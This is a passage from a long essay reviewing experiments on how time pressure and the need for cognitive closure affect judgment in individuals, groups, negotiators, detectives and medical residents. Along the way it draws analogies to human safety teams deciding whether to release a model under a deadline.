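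Participants again had to identify a briefly shown digit from 1 to 6, and could ask for as many more looks as they liked before answering. The experimenters made the task harder by shortening each look from 50 milliseconds to 40, 30 and finally 20, which was too short for most people to see anything useful. They used the number of looks as a measure of effort.

In a first check of the method, 75 students worked without time pressure. On average, they asked for about 1.6 looks at the easiest level, 3.1 at the hard one, and only 2.2 at the impossible one. Accuracy fell from 91% to 36% as difficulty increased.

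In the main experiment, 84 students worked through all four levels. One group had no special instructions. A second had to answer as fast as possible, and whenever they took more than five seconds, they saw a message telling them to speed up. A third heard a dull beep. The experimenters told a fourth group that they would record mistakes, compare each student with the others, and assign each one to a "skilled" or an "unskilled" group. The students without special instructions and those told their mistakes would be recorded asked for more looks as the digits got harder. The students under time pressure and those who heard the beep asked for roughly the same number at every level.

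The theory predicted this interaction. The need for closure made a large difference when the digits were hard but little difference when they were easy, because nobody needed many looks at easy digits. The result also gives some support to Kruglanski's claim that noise and time pressure have the same effect on motivation. Much of the older evidence depends on that claim.

Time pressure and noise also made students less accurate. At the easiest level, 93% of answers were correct without special instructions, 84% under time pressure and 80% with noise. At the moderate level, the figures were 81%, 67% and 65%. To find out whether motivation was responsible, Roets and colleagues split the 37 students without special instructions into high and low scorers on the revised questionnaire.

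| Looks requested per digit | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for closure | 2.43 | 3.54 | 4.46 | 3.93 |
| High need for closure | 2.41 | 2.82 | 3.27 | 2.70 |

Like the hurried students, the high scorers added few looks as the digits got harder. But they were not significantly less accurate than the low scorers, whereas time pressure reduced accuracy as well as effort. Roets and colleagues conclude that time pressure has a "dual effect": it makes people less willing to gather information and uses up some of the capacity they need for the task.

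This is probably right, but the evidence is weak. The comparison included only 37 people, so a real difference in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The other three groups had about 16 people each. Students who feared mistakes scored 72% at the moderate level, closer to the hurried group than to the students without special instructions, though this difference wasn't significant either. The time pressure was also mostly an instruction to be quick, so some of the students who took fewer looks may simply have been following it.

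On hard digits, the high scorers took about a quarter fewer looks than the low scorers and were about as accurate. If more looks don't improve accuracy, stopping early is just efficient.

### Changing the motive without the clock

A cleaner test is to make some people want a quick answer without limiting their time, and compare them with people who are short of time. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) did this in *Two routes to closure* with 111 students. They warned some students about a time limit of unknown length. They told others that intelligent people respond quickly and don't analyse information deeply. They told comparison groups to take care.

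The students then did the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. People take longer when the two conflict, as when the word "red" is printed in green, and the extra time measures how much the meaning distracts them. The delay was 123 milliseconds among students whom the experimenters had pushed towards closure and 166 among the rest, and the two methods of pushing them did not differ detectably. If time pressure simply depleted attention, distraction should have increased.

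Part of this improvement may just come from responding faster overall. Students under time pressure were faster on every kind of trial, and delays tend to shrink when all responses speed up. If the delay had stayed the same percentage of their response time, it would have fallen from 129 milliseconds to about 110. It fell to 87, so general speed accounts for a little under half the drop.

The Stroop result still counts against the idea that hurry makes people worse at everything. Hurried people may even become better at ignoring whatever doesn't serve their task. That helps when they have to ignore the word "red" to name the color it's printed in, but it's dangerous if they also ignore a test result that doesn't fit their conclusion.

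On harder tasks the two methods had different effects. Kossowska and colleagues describe experiments from 2013 in which people had to reason about relations between other people. With a time limit, participants tended to stop reasoning too soon and made more errors when the crucial fact came late. Participants who had only heard that quick reasoning was valuable relied more on facts that matched what they already believed, and the timing of the crucial fact affected them less.

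If that pattern holds more widely, some of the primacy effect in the older time-pressure experiments may have come from reduced mental capacity. Hurried people could have missed the later information simply because it came late, even if they had no belief to protect. A safety team might then make two different mistakes before a launch: overlooking a result that came in on the last afternoon, and explaining away an early result that contradicted what the team expected. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu's experiments with negotiators suggest that motivation accounts for much of the effect of time pressure, but a busy team could well have both problems.

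### The disagreement about confidence

Kruglanski and his colleagues found, as his theory predicts, that people who want closure feel surer of their answers, including under time pressure. But in a Dutch study, *Need for cognition and external information search* (1993), participants were less confident in their decisions under time pressure, though they worked faster. The 90 participants, aged 16 to 72, chose between options after looking up facts on an information board.

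The study also measured need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy thinking and is a different trait from need for closure. Time pressure changed the search strategy only among people who didn't much enjoy thinking. Under pressure, they looked up many facts about some options and few about others, which suggests that they were relying on rules of thumb.

The lower confidence fits the capacity explanation well, because people who know they have rushed should feel less sure. But it may contradict Kruglanski less than it seems to, because people using an information board can see how much they are leaving out. In the experiments that found higher confidence, people often had to think of the alternatives themselves, so they couldn't tell which ones they had missed.

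If hurried teams are confident because they have stopped thinking of problems, a team with a written list of the tests it has skipped should be less confident than an equally hurried team without one. This would be easy to test, and the list might be useful anyway. Until someone tests it, a team's confidence under a deadline is poor evidence of whether the deadline changed its motivation or only its mental capacity. A confident team may have stopped thinking of problems, and an unconfident team may be short of time without especially wanting to finish.

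### When it makes sense to stop early

A third explanation is that time is valuable, so a sensible person stops looking when another fact is worth less than the time it would take to find. This explanation requires neither a special desire for closure nor a shortage of attention.

Suppose Anna has until six o'clock to decide whether to take a flat, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is bad. A good flat would be worth £500 to her and a bad one would cost her £1,000, so taking it now is worth 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,000 = £200 on average. An inspection would tell her for certain, and she would then take the flat only if it was good, which is worth 0.8 × 500 = £400 on average. But the inspector can't come until tomorrow, and there is a 60% chance that the flat will be gone by then. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 400 = £160, which is less than the £200 from taking it now.

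So Anna should sign today, even though the inspection would have told her exactly what she wants to know. Her early decision is reasonable even though it looks like seizing, and so is accepting weaker evidence as a deadline gets closer. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, point out that the best strategy can require people to change how they trade speed against accuracy partway through a decision. They found signs that people do this in simple visual choices.

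Even in such simple choices, researchers can't easily tell whether hurrying also makes people worse at processing evidence. *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prior-informed perceptual decision-making in humans* compares two mathematical models of choice under speed pressure. According to the standard model, people took in evidence less effectively when hurried, while according to the other, they took it in more effectively, which made up for some of the accuracy they lost by deciding on less evidence. So the same behaviour can look like reduced capacity or a deliberate trade of accuracy for speed, depending on the model.

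The rational explanation works less well for freezing. Suppose former tenants complain of mould in 80% of bad flats and 10% of good ones. After the former tenant warns her about mould, she should multiply the odds that the flat is bad by 80/10, or 8, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The odds were 1 to 4, so they become 8 to 4, a probability of two thirds. Taking the flat is now worth ⅓ × 500 − ⅔ × 1,000 = −£500, so she should turn it down.

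A deadline can justify gathering less information, but not giving too little weight to what one already knows. Anna had a good reason not to wait for the inspection, but she has already heard the tenant's warning, and using it takes no extra time. Anna's calculation doesn't depend on the time of day or the order in which she learned the facts. If she had heard about the mould before seeing the light rooms, she would have multiplied the same numbers and reached the same answer.

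There are exceptions, though they are narrower than they look. A 200-page report takes time to read even if it is already on the desk, so someone with an hour left may be right not to open it. Anna could also discount the tenant's warning if she had reason to think he bore a grudge, provided she would have discounted it just as much at ten in the morning. And once she has signed a lease, the expense of moving may justify staying in a flat she now believes is mouldy, but it wouldn't justify believing that the walls are dry.

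### Observations that could tell the explanations apart

The three explanations overlap, but they don't predict the same thing everywhere.

| Observation | Too little capacity | Strong desire for an answer | Sensible stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts in a different order | Early facts count for more if people fail to take in the later ones | Early facts count for more even when people have taken in the later ones | Order makes no difference to facts people have taken in |
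| Confidence | Lower, if people notice what they missed | Higher, if they think of fewer alternatives | Lower when they have seen less evidence |
| A short, clear warning at no cost | People use it if they have the attention | People discount it if they already have an answer | People give it full weight |
| A later deadline | Judgment improves once people take in what they missed | People become more open, unless they now want that particular answer | People search again if it is worth the cost |

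Order effects are the most common evidence, but on their own they do little to distinguish a change in motivation from a loss of mental capacity. Experimenters could learn more by asking participants afterwards to recall the later facts. Participants who have forgotten those facts probably ran out of capacity, while those who recall them accurately but still give them less weight than if they had come first are much better examples of freezing.

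The brief warning is a stronger test of whether people are being sensible. It should be a sentence or two long and obviously relevant, so that a lack of time can't explain why someone ignores it. Webster and colleagues came close to this test with tired students, who used later information again when held accountable, but the study involved tiredness rather than a deadline.

Extending a deadline gives people more mental capacity and also makes an immediate answer less valuable, so either change could explain an improvement in their judgment. An experimenter could hold working time constant by telling half the participants, after they had formed an opinion, that the deadline was now a week away, and then giving everyone the same ten minutes with the same new evidence. If the people with the later deadline changed their minds more, extra time couldn't be the reason, although worry about the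 deadline might still have distracted the others. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

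## Experiments with groups and negotiators near a deadline

In 1991, Kruglanski and Webster published four experiments on how groups treat a member who disagrees. In one of them, they postponed a deadline partway through the discussion. This matters for release verdicts because developers usually reach them in meetings, where a tester's knowledge affects the verdict only if she mentions it and the others take it seriously.

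### Disagreeing late in a discussion

Groups of scouts in Tel Aviv had to choose a site for their annual two-week work camp. They could go to Naan, an established kibbutz with swimming pools and tennis courts, or Ktorah, a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The scouts were idealistic and overwhelmingly preferred Ktorah. In each group, the experimenters recruited one member of average popularity to argue for either Ktorah or Naan.

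The experimenters also varied when this member spoke. Suppose, for illustration, that the scouts expected to talk for 30 minutes. In some groups he spoke at minute 5, with 25 minutes left, and in others at minute 25, with 5 left. In a third set of groups he also spoke at minute 25, but the experimenters had extended the deadline, so 25 minutes remained.

The recruited member's timing made a significant difference to what the scouts thought of him afterwards only when he dissented from the majority. Early dissent did not significantly lower their opinion of him. Dissent just before the deadline lowered it most. Dissent at the same point with the deadline put back also lowered it substantially, but significantly less.

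The two late dissenters interrupted discussions that had gone on equally long, so the difference in how the scouts treated them is good evidence that the deadline made the scouts harsher. But having plenty of time left didn't fully protect a late dissenter. By then the others had probably reached agreement, and he was asking them to start again. If safety reviews work the same way, postponing a launch would make a late objection more welcome, but still less welcome than an early one.

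The other three experiments used noise instead of a deadline. At the University of Maryland, students who favoured drug testing for athletes discussed a case of compulsory testing with two of the experimenters' accomplices, one of whom argued against the testing. They rated this dissenter lower in a noisy room than in a quiet one.

To check whether the irritating noise had just put people in a bad mood, Kruglanski and Webster let some groups decide by majority vote instead of requiring everyone to agree. In those groups, noise didn't lead to rejection of the dissenter. In another experiment, noise made students rate someone who vocally agreed with the majority more highly, which a bad mood wouldn't explain either.

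Under majority rule, the dissenter can't delay the decision, which is probably why the students stopped minding her. The others can also outvote her without answering her. All four experiments measured what people thought of the dissenter, not how much weight they gave her argument. The scouts were choosing between comfort and idealism, so there was no correct answer.

Kruglanski and colleagues later treated the rejection of dissenters as part of a wider pattern. In *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), they named it "group-centrism" and included pressure to agree, support for autocratic leaders and resistance to change. Some of the evidence comes from Pierro and colleagues, who found in 2003 that time pressure made groups more centralized, with some members making and receiving many more of the contributions than others.

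In a 1999 study, De Grada and colleagues put people with similar questionnaire scores together in groups of four, who played managers dividing a cash prize among deserving candidates. Members of groups high in the need for closure reported more pressure to conform, and observers who watched the videos without knowing which groups had scored high also saw more of it. The study had only ten groups, five of each kind.

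### Facts that only one member knows

In a release decision, unlike the choice of a campsite, one person may know a fact that should change everyone's mind. Psychologists study this with a *hidden profile*, a task in which each member's own information favours a worse option, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling the facts that each member alone knows.

Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, had groups of three play managers choosing which of two cholesterol drugs to market. Leaving out neutral facts, he distributed the information like this:

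| Number of facts | For Drug A | Against Drug A | For Drug B | Against Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Known only to one member (each) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total on each member's sheet | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total if the group pools everything | 9 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

Each member sees seven points for Drug A and four against, so Drug A looks better. But each member has a different four points against it, so the group has twelve in total. When 49 students read all the facts, 82% preferred Drug B. The 354 participants each read one sheet, and 87% of them preferred Drug A before the discussion.

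Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time on facts everyone already knows. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, distinguishes this bias from a bias towards the options members preferred at the start. Only the bias towards initial preferences resembles freezing. If nobody mentions the drawbacks of Drug A, the group can choose it without anyone resisting contrary evidence.

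The psychologists Janice Kelly and Steven Karau used a similar drug task in 1999. They told some groups of three to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as long as they needed, and they varied which drug members preferred at the start. When members had all the facts and leaned towards the better drug, time pressure helped them choose it. When they mildly preferred the worse drug, time pressure made them less likely to discover their mistake.

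Kruglanski would expect the results so far, because hurried groups went further in the direction they were already leaning. But when members *strongly* preferred the worse drug, time pressure tended to help them find the better one. Kelly and Karau hadn't predicted this result, and it only approached statistical significance.

Bowman suspected that the 1999 experiment's method had affected its results. Even the hurried groups had reported feeling little time pressure. They had also imagined reporting their decision to the company's president, which might have made them more careful, and their instructions put more emphasis on getting the right answer.

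He therefore ran a new experiment with 118 groups whose members mostly began with a strong preference for the worse drug. Groups that chose correctly could win $60 in a lottery, but hurried groups also had to be among the fastest to qualify. Some groups had to discuss the drugs from memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some had sheets that underlined the facts only that member knew.

| Groups that chose the better drug | Hurried | Unhurried |
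|---|---|---|
| From memory | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| With fact sheets | 7 of 30 (23%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| With unique facts underlined | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All groups | 16 of 60 (27%) | 26 of 58 (45%) |

Time pressure reduced accuracy this time. Hurried groups were right less often than unhurried ones by 18 percentage points, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 35. Even the unhurried groups were right slightly less than half the time. Hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, compared with about twelve for the others, and said they had concentrated more on facts that everyone knew.

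Hurried groups with underlined sheets did roughly as well as unhurried groups with plain ones, so underlining seems to have helped about as much as removing the time pressure. The comparison is rough because only 14 hurried groups had underlined sheets. Still, a team that can't move its deadline could easily ask each member to mark the information only they have.

In his Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau also found that labelling the unique facts improved decisions. In that experiment, time pressure worsened decisions only when members began with a strong consensus on the wrong drug. This contradicts the 1999 experiment on both mild and strong preferences. When members strongly prefer the wrong option, time pressure is more likely to harm decisions than not, since two of the three experiments found harm and the third's result wasn't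 significant. For mild preferences, the evidence is split.

Strong agreement on the wrong answer is also the most worrying case for a release verdict. Everyone on a team may have seen the same reassuring results, while the bad results are split among specialists who each know of one or two.

### Why hurried groups miss the answer

None of these drug experiments shows that hurried groups *wanted* closure more. Bowman's groups had a financial reason to stop early, and four minutes may not have been long enough for them to hear the facts they needed. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance by limiting people's capacity to think.

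The review also separates performance from productivity. Per minute of discussion, Bowman's hurried groups found the better drug about twice as often as the unhurried ones. Trading accuracy for speed in this way would suit a team with a hundred small decisions to make, but it would be a serious mistake for a team with a single important one.

In *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, Karau and Kelly (2004) present a model in which time pressure makes groups focus their attention on whatever seems most central to the task. This helps a group's performance if those things lead to the right answer and harms it otherwise. Bowman points out that the model can explain both his result and the opposite one from 1999, since it doesn't predict precisely which facts will stand out.

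Among hidden-profile experiments, one that Webster ran in 1993 gives the most direct evidence on the desire for closure. Groups of three drank orange juice with a moderate dose of vodka, a low dose or none, and then chose among candidates for a student office. The alcohol, like the noise in other experiments, was meant to raise the need for closure. All three members knew the same 18 of the 36 facts about the candidates, and only one member knew each of the others.

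The more alcohol groups drank, the fewer unique facts they raised and the less often they chose the best candidate. But these differences disappeared among groups that expected to explain their decision to the experimenter on tape. This suggests that motivation mattered, as with the tired students in Webster's later hiring experiment.

Webster also reported that the desire for closure statistically accounted for the effect of alcohol. This is less convincing because her measure combined the desire to agree quickly with confidence in the group's choice, and a group could be confident simply because it never heard the facts that counted against its choice.

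Disagreement can help groups with hidden profiles. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, studied groups of three choosing a professor and proposed that a member who starts with a different preference leads the group to a better choice. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, also describe dissent as an aid to good decisions. If deadlines make groups less tolerant of dissent, as they did with the scouts, groups may lose this help when they have little time to find the missing facts any other way. A direct test would give a crucial fact to a member who dissents late and measure whether the group used it.

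Time pressure doesn't harm every team. Bowman cites a 2000 study by Sethi in which product development teams under time pressure did not produce lower-quality products, and a 1981 study by Kerr in which mock juries followed similar decision processes under different time limits. Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015) studied 111 project teams in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* and found that the effect of time pressure depended on how well leaders helped the team manage its time. Kearney (2022) ran an experiment with 142 four-person teams in *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* and found that perceived time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than others, because members withdrew from the team and information exchange then improved its performance less.

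### Negotiators who misjudge the other side

Negotiation offers another way to study freezing, because many negotiators begin with the same mistaken belief. They assume that the other side wants the same things just as much as they do, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Pietroni (2008) describes this "fixed-pie perception" as one of the main reasons negotiators miss agreements that would suit both sides better.

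Suppose Anna and a landlord disagree about when she moves in and how long the lease will be. Moving in early is worth £300 to Anna, and a short lease is worth £100. Having her move in late is worth £100 to the landlord, and a long lease is worth £300. If they meet halfway on both points, each gets £200 of value. If Anna moves in early and signs a long lease, each gets £300.

Researchers call this kind of trade an *integrative agreement*. Anna won't propose it if she thinks the landlord cares as much about the date as she does. He may drop hints that he doesn't, such as agreeing readily to an earlier date while refusing to shorten the lease. To use these hints, she has to revise her initial beliefs.

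Carsten De Dreu reported two experiments in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003). In the first, negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the second, they were less likely to revise an unfounded fixed-pie belief during the negotiation, and as a result they reached less integrative agreements. The second experiment is closer to a real case of freezing than most of the evidence from groups, because the negotiators already held the belief and De Dreu tracked whether it changed.

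De Dreu concluded that time pressure had these effects because it raised the need for closure. The argument is a form of what statisticians call mediation. Suppose time pressure makes negotiators 20 percentage points less likely to correct their mistake. If they also report wanting closure more, and the gap shrinks to 5 points when we compare people who want it equally, then the desire for closure seems to account for the other 15. (These numbers are invented.)

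Such an argument is weaker than an experiment that changes the desire for closure directly. Experimenters can randomly assign time pressure, but they only measure how much closure the participants then want. Someone who is struggling to keep up may both want the negotiation to end and miss the other side's hints, without either causing the other.

### Why hurried negotiators agree more often

Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled earlier studies and found that high time pressure led to more concessions, more cooperation and more agreements. If time pressure closes people's minds, we might expect the opposite, with hurried negotiators refusing to compromise and failing to agree. Time pressure affected strategy more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was tough and inflexible.

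This can be reconciled with De Dreu's results, because an agreement can be both quick and poor. If Anna and the landlord meet halfway on every issue, both make concessions and they reach a deal, which counts as a success in a study that tallies agreements. But together they are £200 worse off than they could have been. People who want the matter settled should find this sort of compromise attractive. Anna can also make concessions while remaining quite wrong about what the landlord wants.

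*Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004) supports this explanation. Negotiators in that experiment got stuck early less often under high time pressure than under low. But those who got stuck while negotiating about interests, meaning what each side stood to gain, often began looking for mutually beneficial trades later. Those under low time pressure made this switch more and reached better joint outcomes. In a review, De Dreu (2014) advises institutions to give negotiators a low-pressure environment.

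The benefit of getting stuck did not extend to negotiations about values, where the sides disagree about what is right. If a safety team and a product team disagree about how much risk to the public is acceptable, extra time may help them less than it would in a disagreement about which tests to finish first.

Time pressure doesn't always make negotiators more accommodating, so distinguishing quick agreements from good ones doesn't explain everything. Mosterd and Rutte, in *Effects of time pressure and accountability to constituents on negotiation*, used a game modelled on "chicken", in which each side gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both lose badly if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but not when they had to answer to constituents.

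This complicates the idea that accountability protects people from closing their minds too early. The drinkers in Webster's experiment had to explain their decision to an experimenter who had no obvious favourite among the candidates, so the best way to justify it was to discuss the candidates carefully. A negotiator's constituents usually want a particular result, and she can please them by refusing to compromise. Making a safety team accountable may therefore help much less if the people it answers to want its approval.

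## Experiments with police investigators and clinicians

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, who judged imaginary strangers, drugs and job candidates. Detectives and doctors are trained to weigh evidence, often have to do it in a hurry, and know that someone may go to prison or die if they are wrong. If people seize and freeze mainly because they are inexperienced or have nothing at stake, these professionals should do it much less.

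### A witness who doesn't fit

Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag, psychologists at Göteborg University in Sweden, tested this in an experiment they published in 2007, which Ask had already described in his doctoral thesis (Ask, 2006). They gave the preliminary findings of a homicide case to 49 Swedish criminal investigators, who had ten years' experience on average. The prime suspect was a woman with a possible motive. The investigators judged whether she was guilty and how strong the evidence was, then read a witness statement and judged the case again.

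The witness supported the suspect's guilt in the version some investigators received and contradicted it in the version others received. The witness's background and viewing conditions were the same in both. Some investigators had no time limit, while others had 20 minutes, which was less than those without a limit typically took.

Investigators without a time limit adjusted their view of the case to fit the witness's account, while those with a time limit kept their first view whatever the witness said.

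This is more direct evidence of freezing than a primacy effect is, because the investigators wrote down their first view before they received the new evidence.

The investigators also thought the statement was less reliable when it contradicted the suspect's guilt. They gave it less weight and thought the witness had observed the events under worse conditions, although the conditions were identical.

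Some of this distrust is reasonable. Suppose an investigator thinks the suspect is 80% likely to be guilty and that witnesses like this one are right 75% of the time. A witness who points to guilt is then right with probability (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 92%. A witness who points to innocence is right with probability (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 43%. But the investigator should still respond to the second witness by lowering the probability of guilt from 80% to 57%, and has no good reason to decide that the witness had a poor view.

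In a 2008 study by Ask and colleagues, police trainees assessed an identification by a witness who had stood ten metres away. When the identification didn't fit their theory, some objected that ten metres was too far for it to be reliable, but when it did fit, some said that anyone can see what a person looks like from that distance.

In the 2007 experiment, hurried and unhurried investigators marked down the inconvenient witness by about the same amount, so time pressure doesn't seem to have caused the distrust. The unhurried investigators changed their minds despite this distrust, while the hurried ones didn't. The hurried investigators must have read the statement well enough to notice which side it favoured, so they probably didn't ignore it just because they hadn't taken it in.

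The hurried investigators may have repeated their earlier ratings because that was the quickest way to finish the form. The experiment was also small, with about 12 people for each combination of witness and time limit. Ask's thesis describes the hurried investigators as high in the need for closure, but the experimenters changed the time limit, which could also have left people less able to think.

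A 2011 experiment by Ask, Granhag and Rebelius tested motivation more directly. They had 104 investigators read a description of a good investigator that stressed efficiency, thoroughness or neither, and then judge an assault case with a late witness. The witness influenced the investigators most when the description had stressed thoroughness. Fahsing (2016), in *The Making of an Expert Detective*, quotes the researchers' warning that a strong emphasis on efficiency at work can keep pushing people to favour speed over accuracy. If so, constant praise for quick results in an office could have some of the same effects as a deadline.

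Emotion can also affect how investigators treat evidence. In another of the thesis experiments, 61 investigators recalled an event from their police work that had made them either angry or sad. Only the sad ones took account of whether a later witness fitted the main theory of the case. So when a real investigator ignores a witness, we can't assume that a deadline was responsible.

### Investigators who expected guilt

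Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, had earlier tried to give participants different theories of the same case. They told some that the prime suspect might have killed out of jealousy, and others that someone else might have been the killer. Everyone then read the same facts from the investigation.

As the researchers expected, the 68 students thought the suspect was guilty only when they had heard about a motive. The 50 criminal investigators thought she was guilty whether or not they had heard about one.

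The investigators seem to have assumed from the start that the prime suspect was the killer. What the experimenters told them made less difference than it did with the students. This could mean that they were less easily led, but they also made less use of the information that someone else might be the killer.

That theory may come from experience. Fahsing notes that most homicide investigations in Europe end in a conviction, and that 90% of homicide victims in Finland between 2003 and 2011 knew their killer. Detectives who assume that the obvious suspect is guilty will usually be right. The same habit makes unusual cases harder to solve, and detectives may not find out about their mistakes. A safety tester who has approved twenty harmless models might form a similar habit.

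Ask and Granhag measured the need for closure with the questionnaire and expected high scorers to stick more firmly to whichever theory they had received. Among the investigators who had read about the motive, high scorers were less likely than low scorers to acknowledge facts that didn't fit the suspect's guilt, but among those who had read about another possible killer, high scorers were more likely to acknowledge them.

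This reversal fits the theory well, because people who want closure should defend whatever answer they have. But although the two trends differed from each other, neither was statistically significant on its own, and the students showed no such pattern. Ask and Granhag also caution that the trait did not consistently affect people's motivation for the task. According to Fahsing, Eric Rassin failed to replicate the finding with Dutch police officers in 2010.

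The 2007 experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a time limit can stop professionals from updating their views. But the 2005 experiment is only weak evidence that the trait does so, and better evidence that investigators bring strong expectations to a case.

### Feeling rushed with the same amount of time

Detectives can judge prematurely because they never think of an alternative explanation, not only because they resist the evidence for one. Alison, Doran and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of subjective time pressure and individual differences on hypotheses generation*, studied this with 76 police officers who worked through a computer simulation of a rape investigation. They told 35 of the officers that they would get less time than others, although everyone had the same amount.

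The officers who believed they were short of time came up with fewer hypotheses than the others, even though both groups had the same amount of time. They may have wanted to finish, or worry may have distracted them. Officers who tend to feel that time passes slowly kept producing hypotheses despite the time pressure. Experience did not change the effect of time pressure.

Kim (2020), in *The impact of individual differences on investigative hypothesis generation under time pressure*, used the same kind of deception with 133 Korean detectives. Those who felt rushed again produced fewer hypotheses, and their hypotheses were worse when judged against a list that expert detectives had drawn up. This time, the most experienced detectives maintained the quality of their hypotheses better than the others did.

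Kim also measured the detectives' need for closure, and time pressure reduced the number of hypotheses less among low scorers. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in their balloon game, where time pressure significantly affected only low scorers. Kim's study deserves more weight here because the detectives had to keep several possible answers open, which is much closer to what the theory is about. It is still a single study, and the drop in the quality of the hypotheses was not significantly smaller among low scorers.

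A false belief about time was enough to reduce the number of hypotheses, so a team leader could do some harm just by telling people they are behind schedule. She might also do some good by truthfully telling them they have longer than they think.

### From finding a suspect to confirming one

In 2008 a Swedish man found his wife dead beside a lake. The police suspected that he had killed her with a mechanical cutting device such as a lawnmower, although they found no blood or hair on his mower and he had no known motive. They held him for ten days and kept him under formal suspicion for five months. They had found animal hairs on the woman's jacket but did not analyse them further. Much later, a forensic analyst saw a video of a moose attacking someone in Alaska. He and a moose specialist then found moose saliva on the jacket, and the police dropped the case.

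Fahsing and Ask wanted to know when detectives stop looking for whoever committed the crime and start building a case against one person. They called the decisions that can cause this change *tipping points*, and interviewed 35 experienced homicide investigators about them, 15 in Norway and 20 in the United Kingdom.

All of the detectives mentioned decisions to name, arrest or charge a suspect and decisions that settle the main lines of inquiry. They also listed things that make a harmful change of outlook more likely, including time pressure, media attention and heavy workloads.

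The idea comes from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who distinguished the frame of mind in which people choose a goal from the one in which they carry it out. People who are still choosing assess information fairly evenly. Once they start carrying out a plan, they become more optimistic and selective, which helps them finish it. Gollwitzer's account and Kruglanski's both predict that a detective will be less open to new evidence after an arrest. Gollwitzer's explanation is that she has begun a task, while Kruglanski's is that she doesn't want to give up the answer she has.

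An arrest is also much easier to observe than crystallization, but a detective could be certain long before she arrests anyone, or arrest someone while still in doubt.

Tipping points, such as an arrest, can also create deadlines. Police can hold a suspect for only a limited time, so an arrest pushes them to concentrate on that person before the time runs out. Here the early decision comes before the time pressure, which then discourages them from investigating other suspects. Announcing a launch date before safety tests are finished could work similarly.

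Interviews show what detectives believe about their work, so Fahsing and Ask also ran an experiment. They gave 124 officers from England and Norway two missing-person cases and asked for every explanation worth investigating. One case ended with a sentence stating that the police had arrested someone. Fahsing and Ask compared the answers with a list from a panel of 30 senior homicide experts.

| Share of the experts' hypotheses that officers produced | No arrest | Arrest |
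|---|---|---|
| English novices | 30% | 28% |
| Accredited English homicide detectives | 69% | 78% |
| Norwegian novices | 52% | 50% |
| Experienced Norwegian homicide detectives | 51% | 41% |

The arrest had no significant effect. A later experiment with 166 Norwegian police students also found none, although the students produced slightly fewer hypotheses when they learned of the arrest earlier.

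Fahsing points out that some of the officers may have missed a single sentence in a long case file, and that none of them had made the arrest themselves. These are fair objections. If the change depends on having committed oneself, reading about a stranger's decision shouldn't produce it. But the tipping point is still only a plausible idea from experienced detectives that no experiment has yet confirmed. A better test would have officers decide for themselves whether to make an arrest, and then give them evidence against their suspect.

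### What doctors mean by premature closure

The medical term *premature closure* sounds like Kruglanski's *need for cognitive closure*. *The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) defines it as "the failure to consider relevant alternatives after the initial diagnosis". Researchers often name it as the most common bias leading to diagnostic errors.

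One case in ALQahtani's experiments shows how a doctor can reach a premature diagnosis. A 38-year-old man who has had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, for twelve years arrives at hospital with bloody diarrhoea and abdominal pain. The diarrhoea began after he had taken an antibiotic for six days for a respiratory infection. The correct diagnosis is pseudomembranous colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that can follow antibiotic treatment, but a doctor might naturally assume that his ulcerative colitis has flared up.

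A doctor who diagnosed a flare-up and stopped there would have shown *premature closure*, a term that describes the outcome but not its cause. She may have stopped because she disliked being uncertain, which would make it a case of the need for closure. She may also have had six other patients waiting, or not known that antibiotics can cause this illness.

The label also depends on hindsight. If the man had really had a flare-up, the doctor could have stopped at the same moment for the same reason, and nobody would have called it an error. Counts of premature closure therefore can't show how often doctors stop early, or how often stopping early leads to mistakes. To find out, researchers need to hurry some doctors and not others.

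### Hurried doctors

ALQahtani tested the effect of time pressure in two randomized experiments with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. After each case, residents in the time-pressure group saw one bar showing the work left and another showing the time left, with messages that they were falling behind. The feedback was fake, and there was no time limit.

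In the first experiment, with 42 residents in the analysis, the hurried group spent 96 seconds on each case and the others spent 152. On a scale where 1 means that every diagnosis was correct, the hurried residents scored 0.33 on average and the others scored 0.51. In the second experiment, with 75 residents, the hurried group spent 86 seconds on each case and scored 0.44, while the others spent 182 seconds and scored 0.53. The difference in accuracy was half as large in the second experiment, even though the difference in time was larger.

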